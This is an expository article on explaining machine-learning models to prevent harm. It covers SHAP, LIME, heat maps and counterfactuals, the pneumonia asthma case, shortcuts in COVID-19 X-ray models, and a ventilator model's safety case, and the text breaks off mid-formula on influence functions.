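# Explaining AI models to prevent harm in medicine, robotics and financial risk

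## What an explanation is, and how it could prevent harm

An explanation of an AI model is an understandable account of why the model gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. Hospitals, carmakers and banks now use models that learn patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Many of these models, especially neural networks, store what they have learned in thousands or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell why a model gave an output just by reading its weights. People in the field call such models opaque, or black boxes.

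People wanted AI programs to explain their advice before those programs became black boxes. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) points out that MYCIN, a rule-based medical program of the 1970s, had a component for this purpose. In a program like MYCIN, the explanation can come straight from the rules. For a neural network, it usually comes from a second program that probes the network from outside, so both the network and the program explaining it can be wrong.

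Lawmakers and regulators often ask for explanations for safety reasons, reasoning that a person who sees why a model produced an answer is more likely to notice a bad one. This is sometimes true, but many things have to go right between receiving an explanation and noticing a bad answer.

### The vocabulary

Transparency is the broadest of the terms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts, in *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), use it to mean clearly communicating relevant information about a device to the people who need it. That information covers the device's purpose, development and performance and, where available, its logic, meaning how it reached an output. Explainability is the degree to which someone can explain that logic in a way a person understands, so it is only one part of transparency. For example,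 a company can publish its model's error rates and describe the patients in its training data without explaining how the model reached any of its predictions.

Official bodies define "explainability" differently, sometimes in opposite ways. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses "explainability" for why a model gave an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings produced that output. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, uses the two words the other way round. A supplier's promise of an "explainable" model therefore means little until the supplier says which definition it is using.

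The distinction between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations matters more for safety. An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, has workings that a person can read directly. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to an opaque model after training. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) prefer the interpretable model wherever it performs about as well, because the model is its own explanation and so the two cannot differ. They caution that even a simple type of model can be hard to understand if it has too many inputs or too many different kinds of input.

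Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. An explanation can sound sensible without being faithful. Martens and colleagues give the example of a lender whose explanation cites "employment stability" although the model never uses it. Faithfulness is also different from truth about the world. A faithful explanation of a credit refusal gives the system's reasons, which may differ from the reasons the person is a poor credit risk. If a model reasons badly, a faithful explanation describes that bad reasoning accurately, which is what people checking the model's safety want to see.

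In safety engineering, assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Validation is checking, with evidence, that the system does what that use requires. A safety case is a structured argument, often drawn as a diagram, that uses the evidence to show that the system is safe to use in a stated setting. An explanation of a model can be part of that evidence. In finance, model risk is the possibility of loss from decisions based on a wrong or misused model, and systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads from one firm to the whole financial system.

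### How the main methods work

An additive model's structure makes it interpretable. It gives each input its own curve, reads one number from each curve, and adds these numbers to get the prediction. A doctor can look at the curve for age or blood pressure and see how each value affects the prediction. This readability let researchers notice that a pneumonia model had treated asthma as protective.

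The other common methods are post-hoc. Lundberg and Lee introduced one of them, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players who earned them jointly. The players are the model's inputs, or features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for a given case and the base value, which is the average prediction when nothing about the case is known. SHAP adds the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the prediction, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

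Suppose a risk score is 0.10 with neither feature A nor feature B, 0.30 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.50 with both. Together, the features raise the score by 0.40, which has to be divided between them.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
| B first, then A | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

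A receives 0.25 and B receives 0.15, which add up to 0.40. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that express a prediction as a sum of feature shares, only this one meets all three of these requirements: the shares add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls if the model changes so that the feature counts for more.

These shares do not show whether the two features interact. A alone adds 0.20 and B alone adds 0.10, but having both adds a further 0.10, which the method splits equally between them. A different model that scores 0.35 with A alone, 0.25 with B alone and 0.50 with both produces the same shares, even though its features do not interact at all. If the danger lies in the combination, as with two drugs that are safe separately but harmful together, the shares will not reveal it.

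SHAP also has practical difficulties. Most models cannot run with an input left blank, so SHAP fills the gap with an average over the values the missing feature might have taken. A common simplification treats the features as independent, which can create unrealistic cases, such as pregnant ninety-year-olds. The number of feature combinations doubles with each new feature and passes a million at twenty, so most software estimates the shares from a sample. Two runs on the same case can then produce different lists of important features.

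LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains only how a model behaves near one case. It makes many altered copies of the case, by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a picture, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model with only a few terms to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. This simple model, called a local surrogate, is the explanation. It can be accurate near the case but wrong further away. If the original model is highly non-linear even close to the case, no simple surrogate will fit, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the misfit and showing it to the user.

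For images, the usual explanation is a heat map laid over the picture. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) builds one from the last pattern-detecting layer of an image network, which holds a stack of small grids, each recording where a learned pattern appears. The method calculates how strongly the score for a given label, such as "dog", responds to each grid, adds the grids together with those strengths as weights, and keeps only the areas that raise the score. The resulting map is coarse, 14 squares by 14 in some networks. It indicates where in the image the evidence lies but not how the network used it, so a highlighted patch over a cat does not explain why the network labelled it "tiger cat" rather than some other cat.

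Heat maps also provide the clearest evidence that explanations can be unfaithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took trained image networks and replaced their weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing learned was left. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change as this happens. Grad-CAM's maps did, but those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomized. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in an image without using a trained model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the test's outcome depends on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes on images made for the purpose. Still, a map that does not depend on the model is useless for finding the model's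 faults.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for a model to give another output, without describing the model's internal workings. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender telling a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Their method searches for the smallest change to the inputs that moves the output to a chosen value. When they applied it to a model of diabetes risk, they found that one woman's score would have been 0.5 if her insulin reading had been 154.3. This does not show that changing her insulin would change her health, because the method uses no knowledge of cause and effect.

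Which change counts as smallest also depends on how change is measured. On data about law students, one measure led the search to alter mainly their earlier grades, while another led it to leave the grades alone and alter their entrance-exam scores. A counterfactual reveals only some of what a decision depends on. In the same data, one model scored all the students, but to reach an average predicted grade, the search changed the race of Black students and not of white students. A white student's explanation would therefore not have shown that race affected the model's predictions.

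### Four routes from explanation to less harm

No explanation makes anyone safer by existing. Somebody has to do something differently because of it, and there are broadly four people who might.

With an explanation, the developer can repair the model before release. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to sort internet posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and appeared almost entirely in the atheist posts. This is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no sound link to it, so it fails elsewhere. The program was right on only 57% of web pages from other sources, a weakness the original test had not revealed. The researchers then showed its explanations to online workers with no training in machine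 learning and asked them which words to remove. After three rounds, each with new workers, the retrained programs did much better on the new pages. Each final program had taken just under eleven minutes of the workers' combined time.

A regulator, or a validator inside a hospital or bank, can refuse the model or limit its use. Another of the LIME experiments comes close to this situation. The researchers deliberately built a bad classifier that called an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture and a husky if there was not. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students. After the students saw explanations that highlighted the snow, the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three, and the number who named snow or background as a likely cue rose from 12 to 25. The result is striking, but the test was small and rather favoured the explanations,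 because anybody can recognise this flaw once it is pointed out. There was also no sound model for comparison, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations would reduce trust in a good model too.

A user can catch an error as it happens. For example, a doctor may see that a diagnosis rests on the wrong symptom and set it aside. The FDA and its partners hold that access to a device's logic helps clinicians assess its output critically, though they offer this as a guiding principle and cite no trial for it. The user is in the hardest position of the four, because they see only one case and have little time. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An explanation can worsen this bias, because a mistaken output is easier to accept when the stated reasons match what the doctor already believes.

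An investigator uses an explanation after the harm is done. It cannot help the person who was hurt, but the investigator can use it to find the cause and so prevent a repeat. This requires a record of the system's inputs and outputs at the time, because nobody can explain a decision from inputs that no longer exist. The other routes can often do without such a record.

### The four-condition test

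All four routes can fail in the same ways. An explanation lowers risk if it is true of the model, reaches someone who can recognise the fault, leaves that person able to act, and does not cause more harm than it prevents. In the medical, robotic and financial cases that follow, whether an explanation prevents harm depends on these conditions.

Truth is the condition researchers can test most directly. They can scramble the model, as Adebayo and colleagues did, or change the input an explanation names and see whether the output changes. Bank supervisors keep a list of the known ways explanation methods can be inaccurate. But an accurate explanation can also mislead. Martens and colleagues imagine a carmaker that blames a crash on the road surface and human error, which both contributed, but omits its own car's late braking. Most outputs have several correct explanations, so whoever chooses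 one can choose the one that suits them.

Recognizing a model's fault depends on the reader as much as on the explanation. If an explanation shows that a wolf classifier relies on snow, readers can see the fault because they know that snow is not part of a wolf. A chart of how much each of twenty features contributed to a loan decision does not expose a fault this way to a rejected applicant, or to a credit officer who does not know what the numbers mean. Recognizing some faults requires knowing both the subject and how the data were collected, and the people who know one may not know the other.

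To act on an explanation, a person needs authority, time and means. A hospital that bought a sealed product can stop using it but cannot repair it, and a passenger who learns of a fault half a second before impact has no time to respond. Wachter and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps people contest a decision or get a different one next time. Telling a loan applicant that a younger person would have been approved does not help the applicant get a loan next time, but it might give them strong grounds for a complaint.

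The last condition is the easiest to forget, because explanations look harmless. Martens and colleagues illustrate the dangers mostly with constructed but plausible examples. If a card company tells customers it flagged a payment for being a round amount, fraudsters can learn to avoid round amounts. A hospital technician who repeatedly requests the explanation of one anonymous diagnosis may collect enough detail to work out that the patient is a colleague. Computing explanations can also cost more than they are worth. At one cent each, explaining 100 million card transactions a day would cost a million dollars daily, nearly all of it spent on transactions that were not flagged. Harms like these have to be weighed against whatever the explanation prevents, and the fair comparison is with the same model used without an explanation.

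## A pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Home treatment costs less and is safer for low-risk patients, because hospitals carry their own dangers. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model, trained on the records of 9,847 patients and tested on another 4,352. They included a neural network and a model that learned if-then rules anyone could read.

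On one of the project's datasets, the rule learner produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule looked absurd because doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting, and the doctors said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

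The rule correctly described how asthma patients fared with intensive care, but it was dangerous as advice because the team wanted a model to help decide who should get hospital care at all. Cooper and colleagues penalized their rule learner for missed deaths, at some settings counting a missed death as 80 times worse than a false alarm, but such a penalty cannot remove the asthma rule when the asthma patients in the data survived.

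The neural network was the most accurate model, but the team decided not to use it on patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the team could not tell what the network had learned besides the asthma pattern. They could have repaired the asthma problem, for instance by retraining the network without asthma patients, but there might have been others like it. Pregnant women with pneumonia may also receive aggressive treatment, so the network could have learned to treat pregnancy as protective and might recommend sending them home. The team instead used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each input a single weight. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it.

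Nobody found the asthma pattern in the network itself. Caruana and colleagues infer that it was there because the rule learner had found it in the data, which is a reasonable guess. No one can count the patients this decision saved, because the trial that might have used the network never happened.

The team gave up more accuracy on one dataset than on the other. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who lived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On one dataset, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the dataset Cooper and colleagues describe, the network led by only about 0.02. They estimated that showing a reliable difference between logistic regression and one of the other models would take about 450,000 patients on average.

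### A model that doctors could read and edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to this second dataset, in which 1,542 of 14,199 patients had died, and fitted an additive model to it. Its form is:

log-odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

The odds of death are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Each f is the curve for one input, and it adds points to the log-odds or subtracts them. A patient with a 10% risk of death has log-odds of about −2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that patient's risk to about 23% or more.

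The model includes terms with two inputs because some inputs matter in combination. Among patients with cancer, for example, the model predicted the highest risk for the youngest, while among other patients the predicted risk rose with age. Caruana and colleagues fitted the single-input curves first, then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs by how much each improved the model, and kept ten. The finished model had 56 terms, 46 for single inputs and ten for pairs. Each pair appears as a coloured grid instead of a curve, so a doctor can still look at it.

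The researchers compared the model with a random forest and LogitBoost, two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. They ran the same comparison on a much larger task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
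| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The readable additive model scored highest on pneumonia, although the best and worst models differed by less than 0.02. On readmission, it tied with the best opaque model. The table doesn't include a neural network, the kind of model the team had rejected, so it doesn't show how the two compare. Caruana later wrote that the additive model was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s.

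As expected, the new model had learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time the pattern had its own graph. A doctor who sees the graph can set the asthma term to zero, so that asthma no longer affects the predicted risk, or redraw the graph so that asthma raises it. Neither edit changes the other terms. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not raise or lower the model's predictions overall.

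Other graphs revealed problems that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, and Caruana's slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, add heart disease and an obstructed airway. As with asthma, the cause is probably early and aggressive care. The heart-rate graph showed no patients with a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because the database stored both normal and missing readings as zero. Nobody could tell the two apart.

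This case was unusually well suited to a useful explanation. The graphs are the model's own arithmetic, so they show exactly how it makes predictions. The doctors reading them knew that asthma is dangerous and how hospitals treat it, and the team could change the model before any patient depended on it.

This would be harder to repeat on a bigger model. The readmission model had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues did not try to look through them all. For each of three patients, they showed the six terms that added most to the patient's risk. That is a sensible way to explain a prediction, but a poor way to find faults that affect other patients.

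### What editing fixes and what it leaves

Setting the asthma term to zero stops the model from treating asthma as protective, but the model then treats a dangerous condition as harmless. To correct the term, we would need to know how many asthma patients would die if they stayed at home, and the data can't show this because every patient in them had been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues state that they had to assume a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, an assumption that fails for asthma patients.

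Any other condition that makes hospital staff hurry will also look less deadly to the model than it is. Someone editing the model can correct only the cases they notice, and they have to guess the size of each correction. Sometimes they cannot even tell whether a correction is needed. For example, the model's predicted risk jumps at age 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not say whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently or whether the jump is an accident of the data. They warn that the graphs show correlations and that a graph can change when someone adds or removes another input and retrains the model.

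That warning also explains why deleting asthma from the data is a poor fix. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues listed it among the ways to fix the neural network, but by 2017 Caruana was telling audiences that removing such variables does not solve the problem. Wheezing and chronic lung disease partly identify the same patients, so a model trained without the asthma variable can wrongly treat those conditions as signs of lower risk instead. Caruana advises keeping the variable during training, so that its own term captures the effect, and then editing that term.

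A trial that sent patients home at random would supply the missing numbers, but Cooper and colleagues rejected it as unethical. They proposed instead to study records of patients treated at home and patients treated in hospital, and to predict each patient's outcome separately for the two settings. They also suggested giving the finished tool to a random half of doctors, to see whether more of their patients could stay at home without worse outcomes. Neither a graph nor an accuracy score can replace this second trial, because it would test how using the tool affects patients.

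The unedited model might be the right one for other purposes. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under ordinary care should keep the asthma term as it is. Readers of the graph therefore need to know what the model is for as well as what it has learned.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray models

In 2020, many research groups built models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Unlike the asthma pattern, which reflected a real fact about patients, some of what these models learned had nothing to do with patients. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined the models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Few groups had released their trained models, so they followed the published methods to build and audit hundreds of versions, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

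They suspected a fault from the start because of how the training data had been collected. COVID-19 was new and images of it were scarce, so researchers often took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another. A model can score well on such data by recognizing which collection an image comes from. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where they worked, reports that accuracy fell by half when the three tested their models on X-rays from outside hospitals. Accuracy fell similarly for models trained on images from a single region, which should have had fewer differences between collections.

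They then used heat maps to see what the models relied on. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted arrows, the corners of the image, the patient's diaphragm or the letters that mark the left or right side of the film. Because a highlighted patch is weak evidence by itself, the researchers also tested the models on altered images. When they swapped the text markers between positive and negative X-rays, they found that the models' performance depended on the markers. They also trained a second network to alter negative X-rays until they looked positive to it, and positive ones until they looked negative. The altered images usually fooled the original models too.

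Another group independently reached the same result. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three published COVID-19 models. All three scored an AUC above 0.93 on images from the collection used to develop them, but did far worse on images from elsewhere. Clinicians then reviewed 500 Grad-CAM heat maps and found that the maps tended to highlight bones and soft tissue instead of the hazy patches that COVID-19 leaves across the lungs. One of these misplaced maps was for a correct diagnosis that the model had given with a probability of 0.94.

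The tests at outside hospitals revealed that the models were faulty, and the explanations helped to show why. This is useful because someone who knows that a model reads text markers can cover them up. But the explanations did not allow the kind of repair that was possible with the pneumonia model, because an image network has no term for "corner of the film" that a doctor could set to zero. DeGrave and Janizek mostly recommend better data, with every hospital supplying both positive and negative cases. Their work probably prevented little direct harm, because doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests and DeGrave thought clinical use of the models "rare or nonexistent". Several hospitals had installed one of the models, COVID-Net, though perhaps only for research.

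### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues knew roughly what they were looking for, but in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) consider what happens when nobody knows what to look for. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray.

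To study this, they built models whose faults they knew. In one experiment, they trained models to estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray and pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. In others, they used a pattern of stripes or blurred the background. They then added the tag to images that a model had placed in another age group and counted how often it switched to "pre-puberty". They classed a model as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for this and every other planted signal.

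They tested heat maps from four methods, using a similarity score that is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. When the hand X-ray contained the tag and the model was faulty, the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. An engineer who already suspected the tag could use these maps to confirm the suspicion. But the maps of sound models also highlighted the area around the tag, scoring 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal, even though these models ignored the tag, so an engineer could easily reject a good model because of its map.

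An engineer who does not suspect a problem has only ordinary images without the tag, so the heat maps have no tag to highlight. On the hand X-rays, three of the four methods did produce rather different maps for faulty and sound models, with similarity scores below 0.4, but this is little help to someone who has no sound model for comparison. The blur was a worse problem, because the heat maps did not reliably reveal it even when the researchers knew it was there.

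Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept activation, which measures how far a model's output depends on a concept the user defines with examples, such as "tag" or a clinical sign. It raised fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes, but only when someone had defined those concepts and tested for them. A third method, which ranks the training images that most influenced a prediction, also worked only if the user picked an image containing the shortcut.

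Finally, they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the model was faulty and people had not been warned about shortcuts, those who saw explanations gave a median of 3 and those who saw only predictions gave 4. The explanations made people warier, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only those using concept activation rejected it, with a median of 2. Classifying dog breeds is very different from practicing medicine, and doctors might do better with X-rays, or worse if the fault is as faint as a blur.

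Most of the students in the husky experiment with LIME spotted the snow, which seems to contradict this, but the snow was visible in the pictures they saw. The asthma rule is the more interesting exception, because nobody suspected it and a doctor would not have thought to test it. The team did not have to guess where to look because the rule learner listed every rule it had learned.

Post-hoc explanations may contain some of the missing evidence in a form that people cannot use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compared explanations from models with and without shortcuts and found that they often carry a good deal of information about the shortcut, which people usually cannot see but a program might detect. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that COVID-19 models can exploit an X-ray's contrast and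 sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings. A heat map cannot outline these properties because they belong to the whole image. The researchers proposed training separate "shortcut detective" models, which must pass a set of qualifying tests before anyone relies on them.

In more recent work, some researchers try to prevent shortcuts during training. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* describes one method that adjusts for misleading factors using a diagram of causes and effects, and another that trains on records of where radiologists looked. Others are testing whether heat maps can warn of errors in everyday use. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) takes models developed on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and tests them on outside collections in which people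 have marked where each finding is. The models make many errors even on X-rays from the original source. On 21,834 of these, they scored 0.24 to 0.28 on a measure of how well they find disease without false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

If post-hoc explanations miss faults that nobody suspects, one answer is to stop using models that need them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Her first point is that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are.

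Her second point is that people overestimate how much accuracy they lose by choosing an interpretable model. She holds that on data with meaningful columns, such as age and blood pressure, well-made simple models usually perform about as well as complex ones, and that being able to read a model helps its makers find mistakes in the data and improve the model. When many different models predict about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. She concludes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well, and that anyone selling a black box should at least report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

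The pneumonia project's results support her view. The eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other at every setting Cooper and colleagues examined, even though the neural network had about 600 adjustable numbers and the smallest model had ten.

A one-point difference in the error rate, the share of predicted survivors who died, still matters. American hospitals admitted about 900,000 pneumonia patients a year at the time, so if doctors had sent home the safest-looking 30%, one more percentage point of error would have meant 2,700 more patients a year wrongly marked as safe. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), a later paper from the same project, argues that developers should seek the highest predictive performance they can get. Rudin's rule does not settle what to do when the readable model is slightly worse. A hospital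 then has to weigh errors it can count against faults it may never discover, which test scores do not include. In the asthma case, the network's high score came from patients who had already received the care that future patients might have lost if doctors had relied on the network.

Rudin's position is harder to maintain for images. An additive model of an X-ray would have a curve for each pixel, and the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a doctor. Rudin and her colleagues have built image networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, so a user can see which patches the network matched. This is easier to follow than a heat map, but a neural network still determines what counts as similar, and it could match two X-rays because the same machine took them.

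Text is similarly difficult for readable models. A model can score each word and add up the scores, but it will then count "pneumonia" the same way in "no sign of pneumonia" as in "severe pneumonia". Language models handle the difference easily, but they have billions of weights, which no doctor can inspect or edit one by one. For these models, testing at hospitals that supplied none of the training data is the better first check. Such testing exposed the failures of the COVID-19 models without anyone having to read the models or guess what was wrong.

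## A ventilator model and its safety case

The pneumonia team rejected its neural network because nobody could tell what else it had learned. Jia and colleagues, three computer scientists at the University of York and an intensive-care doctor in Bradford, kept theirs, which clearly outscored the readable models they tried. They used post-hoc explanations as evidence in a safety case for the network.

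The network predicts when a patient is ready to come off a ventilator. *Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jia, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) first described it and explained why the timing matters. About 40% of intensive-care patients need a ventilator, which helps them breathe through a tube in the windpipe. If doctors remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back, as happened with up to a quarter of patients in some studies. If they leave it in too long, the patient risks pneumonia, delirium and damage to the airway. Hospitals have no agreed procedure for choosing the moment. The last step is often a spontaneous breathing trial, in which the patient breathes with little or no help for at least 30 minutes.

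Each hour, the network takes in 25 facts about the patient, such as age, heart rate, level of sedation, ventilator settings and the result of any breathing trial. It returns a number between 0 and 1. A number above 0.5 means the patient should stay on the ventilator, and one below 0.5 means the tube could come out within the hour. The network learned from the records of a Boston hospital, so "ready to come off the ventilator" roughly means that the doctors there took the tube out.

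### Drawing the argument

The York group drew its safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that began at the same university in the early 1990s. The Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its shapes. A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal, and arrows lead from it to the smaller claims that support it. A parallelogram between them can hold the strategy, which explains how the smaller claims establish the larger one. Each line of argument ends in a circle that names a piece of evidence. Other shapes hold a claim's context and any unproven assumptions, and a hollow diamond marks a claim the author has not yet argued for. The notation makes gaps easy to spot, but the Working Group warns that using it does not make an argument true.

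A related York method, AMLAS, sets out what evidence developers should collect for a machine-learning model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, the developers fill in a template argument with their own evidence. They start from the hazards of the whole system. For a cancer-screening model, they would consider how well human experts do the same task and how closely a clinician checks each result, and then set the rates of true and false positives the model has to meet. The method covers only the learned component and relies on others having set the wider system's requirements correctly. Following it fully is a lot of work; *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS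 to a car's emergency brake, lists 34 items of evidence.

The ventilator argument is much smaller, and Jia and colleagues call it partial. Its top claim is that the model meets its safety requirement, "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely", where extubation means taking out the breathing tube. They support this claim with claims about each phase of development.

| Claim | Evidence | State of the argument |
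|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | None given | Left open |
| The choice of model weighs performance against explainability | AUC scores | Complete |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influential training examples | Partial |
| The software is built correctly | None given | Left open |
| The model performs well | AUC scores | Complete |
| Predictions rest on clinically valid factors | Feature ranking | Complete |
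| Predictions are robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Partial |

The word "timely" is the weakest part of the diagram because the requirement doesn't define it with a number, so no test result can show that the model has missed its target. Under AMLAS, the developers would turn it into something measurable, such as the largest share of patients the model may mark as ready too early. The open claim about data also matters, because patients with complete records may differ from the rest. In the first report of the model, Jia and colleagues started from 7,328 adults who had left hospital alive and dropped 4,643 of them because a measurement was missing or plainly wrong.

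### When an explanation counts as evidence

Three pieces of evidence are explanations. An explanation supports a claim only if it would have looked different had the claim been false. Adebayo and colleagues based their checks for heat maps on this idea and illustrate it with CT scans. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same explanations as one trained on the correct diagnoses, those explanations cannot explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

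They ran this check alongside the one that scrambles a network's weights. They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to match more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which a network can do only by memorizing. They then compared these networks' heat maps with those from networks trained on the true labels. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed somewhat, but on images of handwritten digits they still highlighted most of the digit, as a viewer would expect from a sound network.

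Looking at a map is therefore a poor way to judge it. One common method multiplies each pixel's brightness by the network's sensitivity to that pixel. When the researchers randomized several blocks of a network's layers, this method's maps still showed the outline of a bird. The ranking of pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring plus and minus signs, also stayed similar. But the signs had become meaningless, and when the researchers included them, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero.

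A map that passes these checks depends on the network but may still be wrong, and nobody knows what the correct map of a real network looks like. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* avoids this problem by using constructed images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label, so a good map should point to that object. Randomization is still used as a first check. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new kind of image network and finds that they change a great deal.

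The ventilator model uses a table of numbers instead of images, but its explanations have to meet the same standard.

### Choosing the opaque model

The case for using a neural network at all depends on its AUC. The scores below are from the first report and the later safety study.

| Model | AUC, first report | AUC, safety study |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (the chosen model) | 0.94 | 0.923 |
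| Simpler neural network | 0.76 | 0.784 |
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.827 |
| Support vector machine | 0.61 | 0.826 |
| Decision tree | 0.74 | 0.808 |
| Random forest | 0.77 | 0.748 |

Given one patient who is ready and one who is not, the chosen network ranks them wrongly about 8% of the time, compared with about 17% for logistic regression. This gap is much wider than most of those in the pneumonia project, and it's a good reason to prefer the network.

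It is less clear that no readable model could match the chosen network. The score of the support vector machine, an older standard method, rose by more than 0.2 between the two reports, so at least one rival may have been badly set up the first time. The group tried two kinds of readable model, logistic regression and a decision tree, but not an additive model, the kind that did as well as the opaque models on pneumonia. The ranking also depends on the measure. In the first report, the random forest was right 87% of the time and the chosen network 86%.

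### Influence functions and the failed extubations

While preparing the data, the group had to decide how to handle patients whose extubation had failed, meaning that doctors put the tube back within 48 hours. The records list these patients as ready for extubation, though some probably were not, so a network trained on them could learn to recommend removing the tube too early.

To examine this, Jia and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a given prediction. The direct method is to delete one example, retrain the network, see what changes, and repeat for every example, which takes far too long. An influence function instead calculates what would happen if one example counted very slightly more in training. In words, the formula is:

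change in the test case's error = −(slope of the test case's error) × (inverse of the curvature of the training error) × (slope of the training example's error)

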